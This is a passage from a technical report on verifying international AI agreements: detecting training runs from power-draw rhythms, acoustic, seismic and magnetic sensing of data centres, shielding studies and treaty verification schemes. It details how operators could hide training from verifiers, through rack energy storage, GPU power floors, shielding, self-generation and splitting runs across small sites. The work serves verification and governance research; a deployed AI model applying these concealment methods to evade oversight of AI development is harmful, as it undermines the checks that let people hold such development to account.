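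The verifier can search lower frequencies by using longer frames. Frames ten times longer would let the tracker cover 0.03–0.17 Hz just as well as it now covers 0.3–1.7 Hz, but a window would take about 50 minutes instead of five. That delay matters little for a run that lasts months, though Kimpson and colleagues haven't tested longer frames. A slow cycle with abrupt changes also produces lines at multiples of its frequency, so a 0.2 Hz cycle might still be detectable at 0.4 or 0.6 Hz, within the tracker's current range.

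Sources also disagree about how far the power falls. Li and Li put power in the low part of a training cycle at 60–70% of its peak, which fits the 30% drop in the simulation. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing the power draw of server racks, puts the drop at 80–95% for large clusters, and Choukse and colleagues describe GPUs falling almost to idle. A deeper drop would make training easier to detect than the simulation suggests.

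*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike during the exchange instead of a drop. The tracker would respond to either, since it needs only a regular cycle. The paper also notes that when one job runs across several sites, power draw follows the same rhythm at every site. A verifier with meters at two sites could look for this match, which would be hard to attribute to a cooling controller or a backup power unit.

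More recordings would settle many of these questions, but companies treat them as confidential. When someone at a March 2026 webinar asked for real training waveforms, other attendees replied that very few were public, according to the Q&A published by NASPI (2026), a network of grid-measurement specialists. Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to record several GPUs training together, but they don't yet have the hardware.

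### Batteries, power floors and asynchronous training

Data-centre companies have their own reasons to remove this rhythm in their power draw. Repeated swings of tens of megawatts can excite natural oscillations in long transmission lines or the shafts of power-station turbines. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend energy storage in each rack, which charges while the GPUs exchange results and discharges while they compute. If the storage worked perfectly, a meter at the site's supply would record constant power.

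It wouldn't need to hold much energy. For a swing of ΔP, a cycle of T seconds, and a fraction d of the cycle spent computing, the storage must hold

E = ΔP × d × (1 − d) × T

To smooth the power draw of a 100 MW cluster that computes two-thirds of the time and whose power falls by 30 MW once a second, an operator would need 30 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1 ≈ 6.7 megajoules of storage. That is less than 2 kilowatt-hours, a small fraction of an electric car's battery. The electronics are the expensive part, as they have to handle tens of megawatts and switch between charging and discharging twice a second. The storage also goes through 86,400 cycles a day and loses some energy in each. This is still probably cheaper than 93% more compute, and it doesn't slow the training. Kimpson and colleagues left storage out of their simulation, so their estimates of the cost of concealment don't cover what may be the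 cheapest way to hide training from the meter.

The verifier could respond by moving the meter to the GPU side of the storage, where the power draw is still uneven, or by metering the storage itself. Either would restore the signal, but if the storage is in the racks, the meters would have to go there too. Li and Li give a figure of 132 kW per rack for recent NVIDIA systems, so 100 MW would supply about 760 racks. A few meters might be enough, since every rack in a large run draws power in the same rhythm. If half of the racks were involved, a random sample of seven would miss the run less than 1% of the time. The operator would still have to let inspectors into the building.

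Recent GPUs can also smooth their own power draw. NVIDIA's GB200 has a setting that stops power from falling below a chosen floor while a job runs. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%. Because this smoothing happens on the chip, no external meter can measure the unsmoothed power draw. But 90% is the highest floor the GB200 allows, and short peaks can reach 110%, so power can still swing by up to 20% of the rated level.

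Smoothing that satisfies the grid may also leave enough for a verifier to detect. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a large American utility, limits a facility's power swings to 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The 100 MW data centre in Virginia would have needed little or no smoothing to meet this limit. For a 1,000 MW site, suppose that a swing of 10 MW from top to bottom remains, which is an amplitude of 5 MW. If the meter's noise is 0.5% of the reading, as in the simulation, it is also 5 MW. For N readings, amplitude a and noise σ, the ratio of line power to noise power in one frequency bin is

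Na² / 4σ²

A 16-second frame sampled 20 times a second has 320 readings, so the ratio is 80, or about 19 dB. This is a best case, with a steady cadence and no other fluctuations from cooling or unrelated work. Still, to hide the run, an operator would have to smooth its power draw well beyond what the utility requires.

Asynchronous training, which doesn't keep the GPUs in step, would prevent the problem from arising. Choukse and colleagues ask developers to explore such methods for the sake of the grid, although they note that asynchronous training can produce less accurate models or take longer to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues designed their tracker only for synchronous training. When they simulated a run with a much looser rhythm, their three additional classifiers detected it in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces, but that run still had a cycle to detect.

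## Detecting and monitoring a facility from outside its fence

All the power that a facility's computers use arrives through a transformer or a generator and leaves as heat through a cooling system. Much of this machinery is large, noisy and outdoors, so an observer who can't measure the supply cable directly may still be able to monitor the site from outside its fence. Nuclear scientists who monitored similar machinery at research reactors could usually tell from the cooling plant whether a reactor was on or off, in one experiment from over 900 metres away. The same methods could probably show that a data centre is running and roughly how hard, but not what it is computing.

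### What cooling plant, transformers and generators emit

Most of the low-frequency noise of a typical cooling tower comes from its fans, according to *TM 5-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090*, a US military manual. Each passing blade disturbs the air slightly, which produces a tone at the frequency

f = number of blades × revolutions per second

An eight-blade fan turning 160 times a minute produces a tone at 8 × 160/60 ≈ 21 Hz, plus harmonics at multiples of that frequency. Sound below about 20 Hz, called infrasound, is barely audible to people but travels far because air absorbs very little of it. Seismic sensors can also pick up the vibration that fans, pumps and compressors pass to the ground. Both signals show which machines are running, and the frequency of a fan's tone shows its speed.

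Heat is more directly related to the computing load. The heat that cooling water carries away is

P = flow × specific heat × temperature drop

A 10 MW site whose water cools by 6 °C must circulate about 400 litres a second. Anyone who knows the flow can calculate the load from the temperatures of the supply and return pipes. The load is harder to measure from above. Spread over a hectare, 10 MW is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as strong as midday sunlight, but cooling towers release most of their heat as water vapour, so their surfaces stay fairly cool.

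A transformer hums at twice the mains frequency because its steel core changes length slightly in every half-cycle. The hum depends mainly on the voltage, which hardly changes, so an observer can learn little about the load from it. The magnetic field around the supply line is more useful because it is proportional to the current. At 20 kV, a 10 MW site draws about 290 amps in each of the line's three conductors. If they hang a metre apart, the field 50 metres away is about 40 nanotesla. This is less than a thousandth of the Earth's field, but a good magnetometer can measure it. An observer beside a public stretch of the line might therefore get something close to a power-meter reading, perhaps including the regular rises and falls in power during a training run. Other lines nearby would interfere, and the field of a buried cable with conductors 10 cm apart would be ten times weaker.

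Backup generators are loud but normally run only during tests and power cuts, so an observer can learn little about the computing from them. An observer can learn more at a site that generates all its own electricity, because a gas turbine's fuel use and exhaust heat rise with the load. A turbine with an efficiency of 35% releases about 19 MW of waste heat for every 10 MW of electricity.

### Monitoring research reactors by their cooling towers

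The best-studied case is the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It produces 85 MW of heat, and four cooling towers, each with a fan, remove it. The reactor typically runs at full power for about three weeks and then shuts down.

Chai, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismo-Acoustic Signatures*, recorded ground vibration and sound at a single station about 50 metres from the reactor. Their classifier was 98% accurate in identifying whether the reactor was on or off, but less accurate for start-ups, shutdowns and intermediate power levels. A preliminary conference abstract from 2020, *Monitoring Power Levels of a Nuclear Reactor with Seismo-Acoustic Signals*, gives an accuracy of over 80% for the power levels. Ground vibration was more useful than sound.

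The researchers fitted this classifier to recordings labelled with the reactor's true state, and a verifier may not have such labels. Chai, Marcillo and Maceira (2023), in *Analysis of Seismoacoustic Data for the Operational Status of Two Nuclear Reactors*, instead used software that sorts unlabelled recordings into two groups. With vibration data averaged over an hour, the groups matched the on and off periods with over 99% accuracy. Five-minute averages gave poor results for the off periods, possibly because the background noise varied too much. The method also worked reasonably well with the same settings at a 105 MW reactor in Idaho, which suggests that it could transfer to other sites. However, both reactors alternate between full power and shutdown, which makes the two groups easy to separate.

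*Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps* (Chai, Maceira and Marcillo, 2021) used tests of individual fans and pumps to identify which machines the sensors were picking up. Above half speed, a faster fan produced more vibration and more sound. One fan at 80% speed had tones at multiples of about 17 Hz, so its lowest tone at full speed would be about 21 Hz (17/0.8). All 24 temporary vibration sensors, the farthest about 120 metres away, picked up the three pumps beside the towers, but none picked up the two pumps inside the main building. The same fan at the same speed produced different patterns at different sensors, so a detector calibrated in one spot might not work in another.

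*Application of Machine Learning for Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operational Status* identified whether a reactor was on or off with over 90% accuracy, using only a magnetic sensor near the cooling fans. In *Reactor Power Level Estimation by Fusing Multi-Modal Sensor Measurements*, Rao, Greulich and colleagues (2020) estimated a reactor's power level from infrared cameras, infrasound sensors and clamps on power lines. In a test lasting a few hours, their estimate had a typical error of 3.47%. The error was 5.1% using only the difference in pipe temperature and 16.5% using only the current drawn by two of the fans.

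An outside observer would struggle to match the 3.47%, because the cameras needed a view of the pipes and the clamps had to be on the cables. Rao and colleagues also fitted and tested their method on data from a single test campaign with known power levels, so the result doesn't show how well it would work months later in different weather.

### A smartphone 914 metres away

*An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor* (Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues, 2023) tested longer distances. The researchers put smartphones in weatherproof boxes 69, 101 and 914 metres from the Oak Ridge cooling towers, all within the laboratory's grounds, and analysed four operating cycles. At 914 metres, the total sound level didn't follow the reactor's power because other noise, probably including wind, drowned out the fans. When the researchers kept only a tone at 21.4 Hz and its harmonics,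 the sound level followed the power much better.

A rough calculation shows why this helped. Sound spreading through open air weakens by 20 log₁₀(914/69) ≈ 22 dB between the nearest phone and the farthest. The recordings covered 1 to 180 Hz, and eight filters, each 0.1 Hz wide, kept only 0.8 Hz of that range. If the noise were spread evenly over all frequencies, the filters would reduce it by

10 log₁₀(179/0.8) ≈ 23.5 dB

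which makes up for the extra distance.

Cárdenas and colleagues found the tones by comparing recordings at full power with recordings made just before start-up or after shutdown. A data centre may run for years without a complete shutdown, so an observer may have no quiet recording for comparison and would then need another way to tell the site's fans from those of nearby buildings.

The fans also didn't always follow the reactor's power. After one shutdown they kept running for about ten minutes. In another cycle the sound dipped while the reactor was at full power, at about the time a fan tripped. At the end of a third cycle, the sound at all three phones seemed unrelated to the reactor's power. Cárdenas and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the 21.4 Hz tone fell to 18 Hz as the air temperature changed. The weather had slowed the fans by 16%, which an observer could mistake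 for a drop in load.

Maintenance can cause similar mistakes. The Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* describes how the signal from a noisy pump at Oak Ridge disappeared when staff replaced the pump.

### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide network that includes 170 seismic stations and 60 infrasound stations. Each infrasound station has several sensors some distance apart, and differences in when a wave reaches them show which direction it came from. Combining measurements from several stations can locate the source.

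The network can detect explosions from thousands of kilometres away because they release so much energy at once. A one-kiloton explosion releases 4.2 × 10¹² joules in a fraction of a second. A 100 MW data centre would take nearly 12 hours to use that much, and almost all of it would leave as heat rather than vibration. The network is a useful precedent for states agreeing to host each other's sensors, but its range for explosions is a poor guide to how far away those sensors could detect a data centre.

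### Ten thousand processors, a thousand and a hundred

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) examines how small an AI facility must be for outside observers to miss it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 processor, and assumes about 1 kW of power for each.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, and removing it takes an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual on a satellite image.

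A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit found on 43% of US commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside, and a state can bar them from its airspace.

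Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW limit with results from a satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that the limit depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

They give no such limit for sound or vibration, but the reactor experiment allows a rough guess for sound. Suppose that fan noise is proportional to the heat removed. Since sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, a site of P megawatts would be as loud at

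914 m × √(P/85)

as the 85 MW reactor was at 914 metres.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | As loud as the reactor at 914 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 310 m |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 100 m |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning | 30 m |

These distances could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Small fans spin faster and may make more noise per unit of heat removed, and a city has far more background noise than a wooded ridge in Tennessee. Cárdenas and colleagues didn't test beyond 914 metres, so the reactor may be detectable from farther away.

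### Confirming a suspicion and searching a country

Koopmanschap and Barten consider vibration, sound and radio sensing useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching, because the sensors have to be close to the site. If each sensor had a range of 1 km, it would cover about 3 square kilometres. A country the size of the United States or China would need about 3 million of them, and they would also pick up every factory and hospital with a cooling plant.

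A verifier would therefore need a lead from a satellite image, an informant or sales records before placing a sensor. If a state claimed that a suspicious building was an empty warehouse, a few days of recordings could show that it contained heavy cooling equipment running day and night. Unlike a satellite, a sensor outside the facility's fence would still be on the other state's territory, so the verifier would have to get permission or plant it secretly.

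Koopmanschap and Barten expect these sensors to help most with underground sites, where cameras have little to photograph, but they note that damping the vibrations could defeat the sensors. In the Oak Ridge tests, sensors within about 120 metres couldn't pick up pumps inside an ordinary building, so they might not pick up pumps in a deep tunnel either, although large fans and compressors would shake the ground more.

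An underground site would also have to get rid of its heat. Releasing 10 MW into a stream that flows at 1 cubic metre a second would warm it by 2.4 °C, which a thermal camera could detect. In a river with a hundred times the flow, the rise would be only 0.02 °C.

### Electricity records and missing chips

Electricity records are better suited to searching because a utility already has them for all its customers. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's load is high and nearly constant. However, smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. A 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records but doesn't show that the customer is an AI company. A constant load of 100 kW is too common to stand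 out.

The verifier would also need the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a facility could refuse. An operator could stay out of the utility's records by generating its own electricity, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider fairly easy at any scale. At 10 MW, though, the generators would add heat and noise and need a fuel supply, all of which could make the site easier to find by other methods.

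In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list electricity monitoring and seismic sensing among the possible methods, but they would rather track AI chips than rely on detecting secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could track each chip from the factory. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small site. Ten facilities, each with 1,000 H100-equivalents and cooling like a hospital's, might together do the work of a single facility that a satellite would find.

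Tracking new chips doesn't account for those companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. One per cent of those would fill a 10,000-chip facility. They don't think observers can rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if its operator actively conceals it, although hiding the larger one would be difficult.

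### Load and workload

A reactor's load tells an inspector most of what they want to know, because the heat comes from the nuclear reaction that the operator has declared. Inspectors can also check the reaction directly by counting antineutrinos, particles from the core that no practical shield can stop. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) describes detectors that used this method to follow a reactor's power and the gradual change in its fuel. Processors emit nothing comparable, and their heat is the same whether they are training or running inference.

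If power at a 10 MW site falls by 3 MW for a third of a second in each training step, the site produces one megajoule less heat each time. With 100 tonnes of water in the cooling system, that changes the water's temperature by only about 0.002 °C, so the temperature doesn't reveal the timing of the steps. It would still show slower patterns, such as an inference service being busier by day than by night, but these are weak evidence because an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work.

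The load does limit how much computing a site can do. If 10,000 H100-equivalents each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, a 10 MW site can do at most

10⁴ × 4×10¹⁴ × 2.6×10⁶ seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

in 30 days. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The site would need about eight years to reach the highest limit, so an observer who knew its load could be fairly confident that it wasn't breaking that limit on its own. It could reach the lowest in three days. Even a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which is hard to find in the first place, could do so in a month.

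The reactor experiments are most relevant to an agreement that requires some data centres to shut down, because the Oak Ridge sensors were best at telling whether the reactor was on or off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when no other check is good enough. A partial shutdown would be much harder to check. Even if an observer matched the 3.47% error of the best reactor estimate, taken as a share of full power, they could overlook about 3,500 processors at a 100 MW site.

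## How far shielding can silence a facility

Most experiments so far recorded unshielded equipment. In May 2026, MIRI published a study of how well metal, filters and deliberate noise could suppress the signals from an AI data centre. The study aimed to protect network taps, which an operator might bypass by smuggling data over radio, sound or power lines. The same barriers would also work against a passive listener outside the building, who can pick up only accidental emissions. They would hide nearly all the radio signals and most of the sound from the computers, but not the site's power draw or heat.

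### Why a few kilobits per second are acceptable

MIRI doesn't try to block everything. It accepts a leak of a few thousand bits per second, because the things an operator would most want to smuggle are far too large for that. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would take

(70×10⁹ × 8) / 5,000 = 1.12×10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.5 years

to get out at 5,000 bits per second. Secretly training such a model across two enclosures would be harder still. If the two halves exchanged one 8-bit number per parameter every second, they would need 560 billion bits per second, about 100 million times the limit. An operator could use training methods that communicate less, at some cost to the model, but MIRI considers a few kilobits per second useless for ordinary synchronous training.

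MIRI also relies on deterrence. An operator that has signed an agreement and wants to appear compliant loses if the verifier catches a single attempt to cheat, whereas an attacker in ordinary computer security can keep trying until one attack succeeds. Each extra layer of detection therefore makes cheating riskier.

This limit protects only large secrets. At 5,000 bits per second, a 4,096-bit encryption key could leak in under a second, and 54 megabytes, enough for a great deal of source code, in a day. An operator worried about spies would want a much lower limit. The limit is also far above the 33 bits per second that would be enough to detect a training run with a power meter, so an outsider could still tell that a site was training even if it met MIRI's target.

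### Skin depth and the gaps in a metal box

A radio wave that hits a sheet of metal drives currents in the surface, and these cancel the wave as it goes deeper. The skin depth is the distance over which the field falls to about 37% of its strength:

δ = √(ρ / πfμ)

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f the wave's frequency and μ the metal's magnetic permeability, a measure of how strongly it responds to a magnetic field. The wave weakens by about 8.7 dB for each skin depth of metal it passes through. At 800 MHz, where some computer memory radiates, MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 micrometres. A 1 mm sheet is then about 140 skin depths thick and would absorb over 1,200 dB, far more than anyone could measure.

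In practice, the signal gets out through gaps. MIRI cites an experiment in which a receiver picked up signals from a desktop computer's memory from more than 8 metres away when the case had a glass panel, and from about 3 metres when it had a standard metal case. In free space, that difference in range corresponds to only about 9 dB of extra attenuation. A 15 cm concrete wall didn't stop the signal either.

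A narrow slot can leak a lot even if it is very thin, because its length matters more than its width. For a slot of length L, up to half a wavelength, a common rule of thumb puts the shielding at

20 log₁₀(λ/2L)

At 800 MHz, a 10 cm gap in a door seal would reduce the shielding to about 5 dB, and a 1 cm gap to about 25 dB. Air vents need many openings, so builders fill them with metal honeycomb, whose cells are too narrow for radio waves at this frequency to travel along. The signal weakens by roughly 27 dB for each cell width of depth, so a cell 6 mm wide and 25 mm deep weakens it by about 110 dB. In MIRI's example design, cables, water and air also pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends.

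A carefully built enclosure can still perform very well, and MIRI cites tests showing about 100 dB of attenuation between 100 MHz and 10 GHz for enclosures designed to meet specification 94-106, the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). Manufacturers sell shielded single racks with similar ratings. The data sheet for ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) lists up to 100 dB at 10 GHz, and the company's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026), which includes power filters, offers up to 80 dB. AI racks are harder to enclose because they need so much power, cooling and optical fibre. MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, with noise and sensors to make up for its weaknesses.

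Even 80 dB of shielding would defeat the radio methods described earlier. It weakens a signal as much as moving the antenna 10,000 times farther away in free space. ModelSpy recovered network architectures from up to about 6 metres. With this shielding, its antenna at 6 metres would receive as little signal as from an unshielded card 60 km away.

### Deriving the −62 dB limit

MIRI's central figure comes from turning the Shannon–Hartley law around. If a channel has bandwidth B and must carry no more than C bits per second, the signal-to-noise ratio can be at most

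S/N = 2^(C/B) − 1

Memory and processors radiate over a wide range of frequencies, so MIRI uses a band of 1 GHz and a limit of 1,000 bits per second. Then C/B is one millionth, and

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 6.9×10⁻⁷

which is about −62 dB. The noise must be 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. A looser limit of 1% of the bandwidth, or 10 million bits per second, would need only −22 dB.

How much shielding this takes depends on the signal's strength at the start. If an outside receiver would pick up the unshielded signal at 0 dB, an enclosure has to provide 62 dB. If it would pick it up at 20 dB, the enclosure has to provide 82. For a receiver that gets ModelSpy's signal at 0 dB, an 80 dB rack would lower the ceiling to

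10⁹ × log₂(1 + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 14 bits per second

and an accidental signal would carry far less. A patient listener could try averaging, but to recover 80 dB they would need 100 million identical repetitions. At 50 tokens a second, that means staying exactly in step with one GPU for 23 days.

### Deliberate noise

The other way to lower the signal-to-noise ratio is to add noise. MIRI proposes aiming a transmitter at the racks from inside the enclosure, with far more power than the servers normally emit but too little to harm them. The noise has to be unpredictable, because a listener who knew its pattern could subtract it.

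The verifier knows the noise pattern, so its sensor can subtract the noise and keep listening for hidden transmitters. MIRI says others have done this with ordinary radio equipment, reducing the noise by 39 dB. The verifier can instead switch the noise off for brief, unannounced moments and listen then.

MIRI's formula multiplies the effects of the enclosure and the noise, so 40 dB of one and 22 dB of the other would give 62 dB. This works for a hidden receiver in a neighbouring rack, where metal blocks the signal but the noise arrives directly, but not for a listener outside, because the enclosure weakens the noise as much as the signal. If the noise is 22 dB stronger than the signal inside the enclosure, the signal-to-noise ratio outside stays near −22 dB until both are so weak that the receiver's own noise dominates. To protect against outside listeners, either the enclosure must provide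 most of the protection or the noise must be very strong.

### Filters on the power cables

Power cables have to pass through the enclosure, and they can carry signals out. A low-pass filter lets the 50 or 60 Hz mains current through and blocks higher frequencies. According to MIRI, the filter can't cut off much below ten times the mains frequency without wasting power, and commercial filters used for TEMPEST protection usually pass everything up to a few kilohertz or more.

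If each power cable could carry 10,000 bits per second, as in the earlier example, the 64 cables in MIRI's eight-rack unit could together carry 640,000 bits per second. MIRI proposes adding noise to each cable and estimates that this could reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable. Limiting each cable to 30 bits per second, for example, would require a signal-to-noise ratio of about −27 dB and reduce the total to about 1,900 bits per second.

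Neither measure hides the power fluctuations that repeat with each iteration of a large training run. They are slow enough to pass through the filter, and masking them would take random power swings of tens of megawatts. The operator would need energy storage to remove them.

### Air gaps, falling water and optical fibre

Sound crosses poorly between air and steel because steel is much harder to move than air. MIRI estimates that a metal panel reduces airborne ultrasound by about 88 dB and that each right-angle bend in a duct removes another 15 to 25 dB. These figures don't apply to low frequencies. A 1 mm steel sheet would reduce a 500 Hz sound by only about 25 dB and would barely affect the 21 Hz tone from the cooling-tower fans at Oak Ridge. Those fans were outdoors in any case, as a data centre's would be.

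Vibration travels well through continuous solid material, so MIRI's design leaves air between the racks and puts vibration isolators under them. If an isolator and its load naturally bounce at 5 Hz, the isolator passes about

1 / ((50/5)² − 1) ≈ 1%

of a 50 Hz vibration to the floor. It makes vibrations near 5 Hz stronger and doesn't reduce slower ones. To quiet the pumps and fans that the reactor experiments detected, an operator would have to isolate the cooling plant as well.

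Water pipes are harder to isolate because both the metal and the water carry sound, and the water also conducts electricity. MIRI suggests letting the water fall through air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure. This breaks the path for sound and would also expose a cable hidden in the pipe. Grounding the water in the tank deals with electrical signals.

The verifier can stop anyone from using the optical fibres to pick up vibration by converting the light into an electrical signal at the edge of the enclosure and then back into new light. The new light carries the data without the changes that vibration made to the original light. An outside instrument also can't send its own light past the converter into the fibre inside the enclosure.

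### What it would cost

MIRI estimates that parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for each unit of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, the racks cost $32 million, so the protection would add about 0.1% to 0.5%. The steel for the enclosure accounts for only a few hundred dollars. Power filters are probably the largest expense, and also the least certain, because manufacturers mostly make them to order and by hand.

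The estimate assumes mass production for AI data centres worldwide and leaves out the cost of guards and inspections. Taking apart or destroying ten racks to look for hidden devices could cost $40 million. If inspectors chose the ten at random and found nothing, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of the racks contained such devices. Large training runs would also need hundreds of optical converters per unit, and 500 of them at $500 each would cost $250,000, more than the upper estimate for everything else.

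All these figures come from three weeks of reading and calculation by one researcher, who didn't build or test a prototype. MIRI expects parties to an agreement would want to build one and have experts try to defeat it. The individual parts are mostly established technology, so the main uncertainty is whether they would work together around racks that need constant cooling and maintenance. A verifier could check the enclosure quite easily by switching on a radio source inside and measuring how much of the signal gets out.

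### What still gets out

Skin depth increases as frequency falls. At 1 Hz it is about a centimetre in ordinary steel, so a 1 mm sheet absorbs only about 1 dB of a slowly changing magnetic field. Commercial enclosures also shield less at low frequencies. The table compares the data sheet for ETS-Lindgren's *Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) with the requirements that Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015) gives for a lighter type, often made of foil or metallised textile.

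| Field and frequency | Series 81 enclosure | Foil or textile enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, 1 kHz | 20 dB | 10 dB |
| Magnetic, 100 kHz | 100 dB | 30 dB |
| Radio, 1 GHz | 110 dB | 50 dB |

Low frequency also limits how much information a signal can carry. MIRI cites experiments in which researchers deliberately sent data through metal shielding using low-frequency magnetic fields. They achieved 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres in one experiment and 5 bits per second at 12.5 centimetres in another. At 15 metres, the field in the first experiment would be about 60 dB weaker. A listener would learn more from the field around the site's supply line, which lies outside the shielding.

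The average power draw reveals even less. An hourly reading accurate to 1% can distinguish about 100 levels, which is less than 7 bits an hour. The information carried by heat can be estimated in a similar way. In the 10 MW site described earlier, 400 litres of water a second circulate through a system that holds 100 tonnes, so the water takes about 250 seconds to go round. If the system smooths changes in heat over that time, its bandwidth is about 0.0006 Hz, and at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB it could carry about 15 bits an hour.

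Shielding doesn't change a site's power draw or heat, so an observer who can measure either could still estimate the most computing the site could do, as in the 10 MW example.

### What security standards require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists, has drafted the most demanding published requirements for AI facilities. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly withstand the most capable states, and the group wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), calls for radio shielding, power conditioning to prevent analysis of the power line, and walls that meet the sound ratings used for classified rooms. It prohibits windows except where safety codes require them. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need shielded enclosures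 built to NSA 94-106.

However, the draft's unresolved questions include whether racks need to meet the full NSA specification or a reduced one, and whether to isolate the most sensitive systems by rack, room or building. A reduced specification could require far less shielding. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* notes that a room built to the US standard for classified information (a SCIF) doesn't contain radio signals by itself, and often relies on distance from the edge of the site. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* describes a real facility, with windows, that had to provide only 10 to 30 dB of shielding. By the free-space rule, 30 dB would cut the distance at which a signal is readable from 6 metres to about 20 centimetres, which may be enough if nobody can get near the wall.

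Ordinary data centres face much weaker requirements. The US standards agency NIST has a general security control on electromagnetic leakage, but an older version, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *PE-19 Information Leakage*, has priority code P0, meaning none of NIST's standard sets of controls includes it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, found that outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against emanations.

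For now, an AI company without classified work can largely decide for itself how much to shield. New standards may change this. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on a government framework for AI data centres, the SL5 draft and a standard for the less demanding Security Level 3. But NIST's latest draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), sets no requirement for emanations and leaves the building and its physical infrastructure to a separate project.

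### Keeping out spies and verifiers

A verifier's antenna outside the fence receives the same signals as a spy's, so an operator can't shield a facility against spies without also shielding it against verifiers. A facility built to the SL5 draft would therefore defeat most of the outside methods described so far. Shielding is also weak evidence that the operator is cheating, because an honest company has good reason to protect its models from theft, and a state hiding a forbidden training run could give the same reason.

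The verifier could put its sensors inside the shielding instead, as MIRI proposes, but the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would make this difficult. It bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and connections to outside networks from the protected areas, and requires an escort for anyone without the highest clearance. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the models. Gargiulo and Kulp's electrical current probe took ten million readings a second. At 16 bits each, that is 160 million bits per second, or 32,000 times MIRI's example limit of 5,000 bits per second.

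The verifier's equipment would therefore have to analyse the readings inside the facility and send out only the result. One yes-or-no answer every five seconds is 0.2 bits per second, too little for an operator to reasonably call a threat to its models. But the operator would still need assurance that the equipment sent nothing else, and the verifier that the operator hadn't altered the equipment.

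A power meter on the site's main supply avoids much of this conflict because it sits outside the shielding and records little data. At 33 bits per second, leaking the 70-billion-parameter model through the meter's readings would take more than 500 years, even if someone deliberately encoded the model in the power draw. But the operator would have to let the slow variations in power draw from training reach the main supply, and the SL5 draft doesn't specify whether its power conditioning should remove them.

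## Emanation sensors in proposals for AI treaties

Placing sensors inside a shielded facility, or keeping the slow power variations measurable at its main supply, would need the operator's consent and probably its government's. A treaty would have to set the terms. Three detailed verification schemes published since July 2025 include emanation sensors, but they differ on what the sensors are for, and none would rely on sensors alone.

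### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give sensors the largest role. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic fields
4. whistleblower programmes
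5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work.

The scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

The sensors would support compute accounting, which compares the computing a site has done with the computing its operator has declared. Sensors can't show whether a declaration is true, so the verifier would also rerun random parts of the declared work on computers it trusts. If the results match and the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing, little of it could have gone to a secret project.

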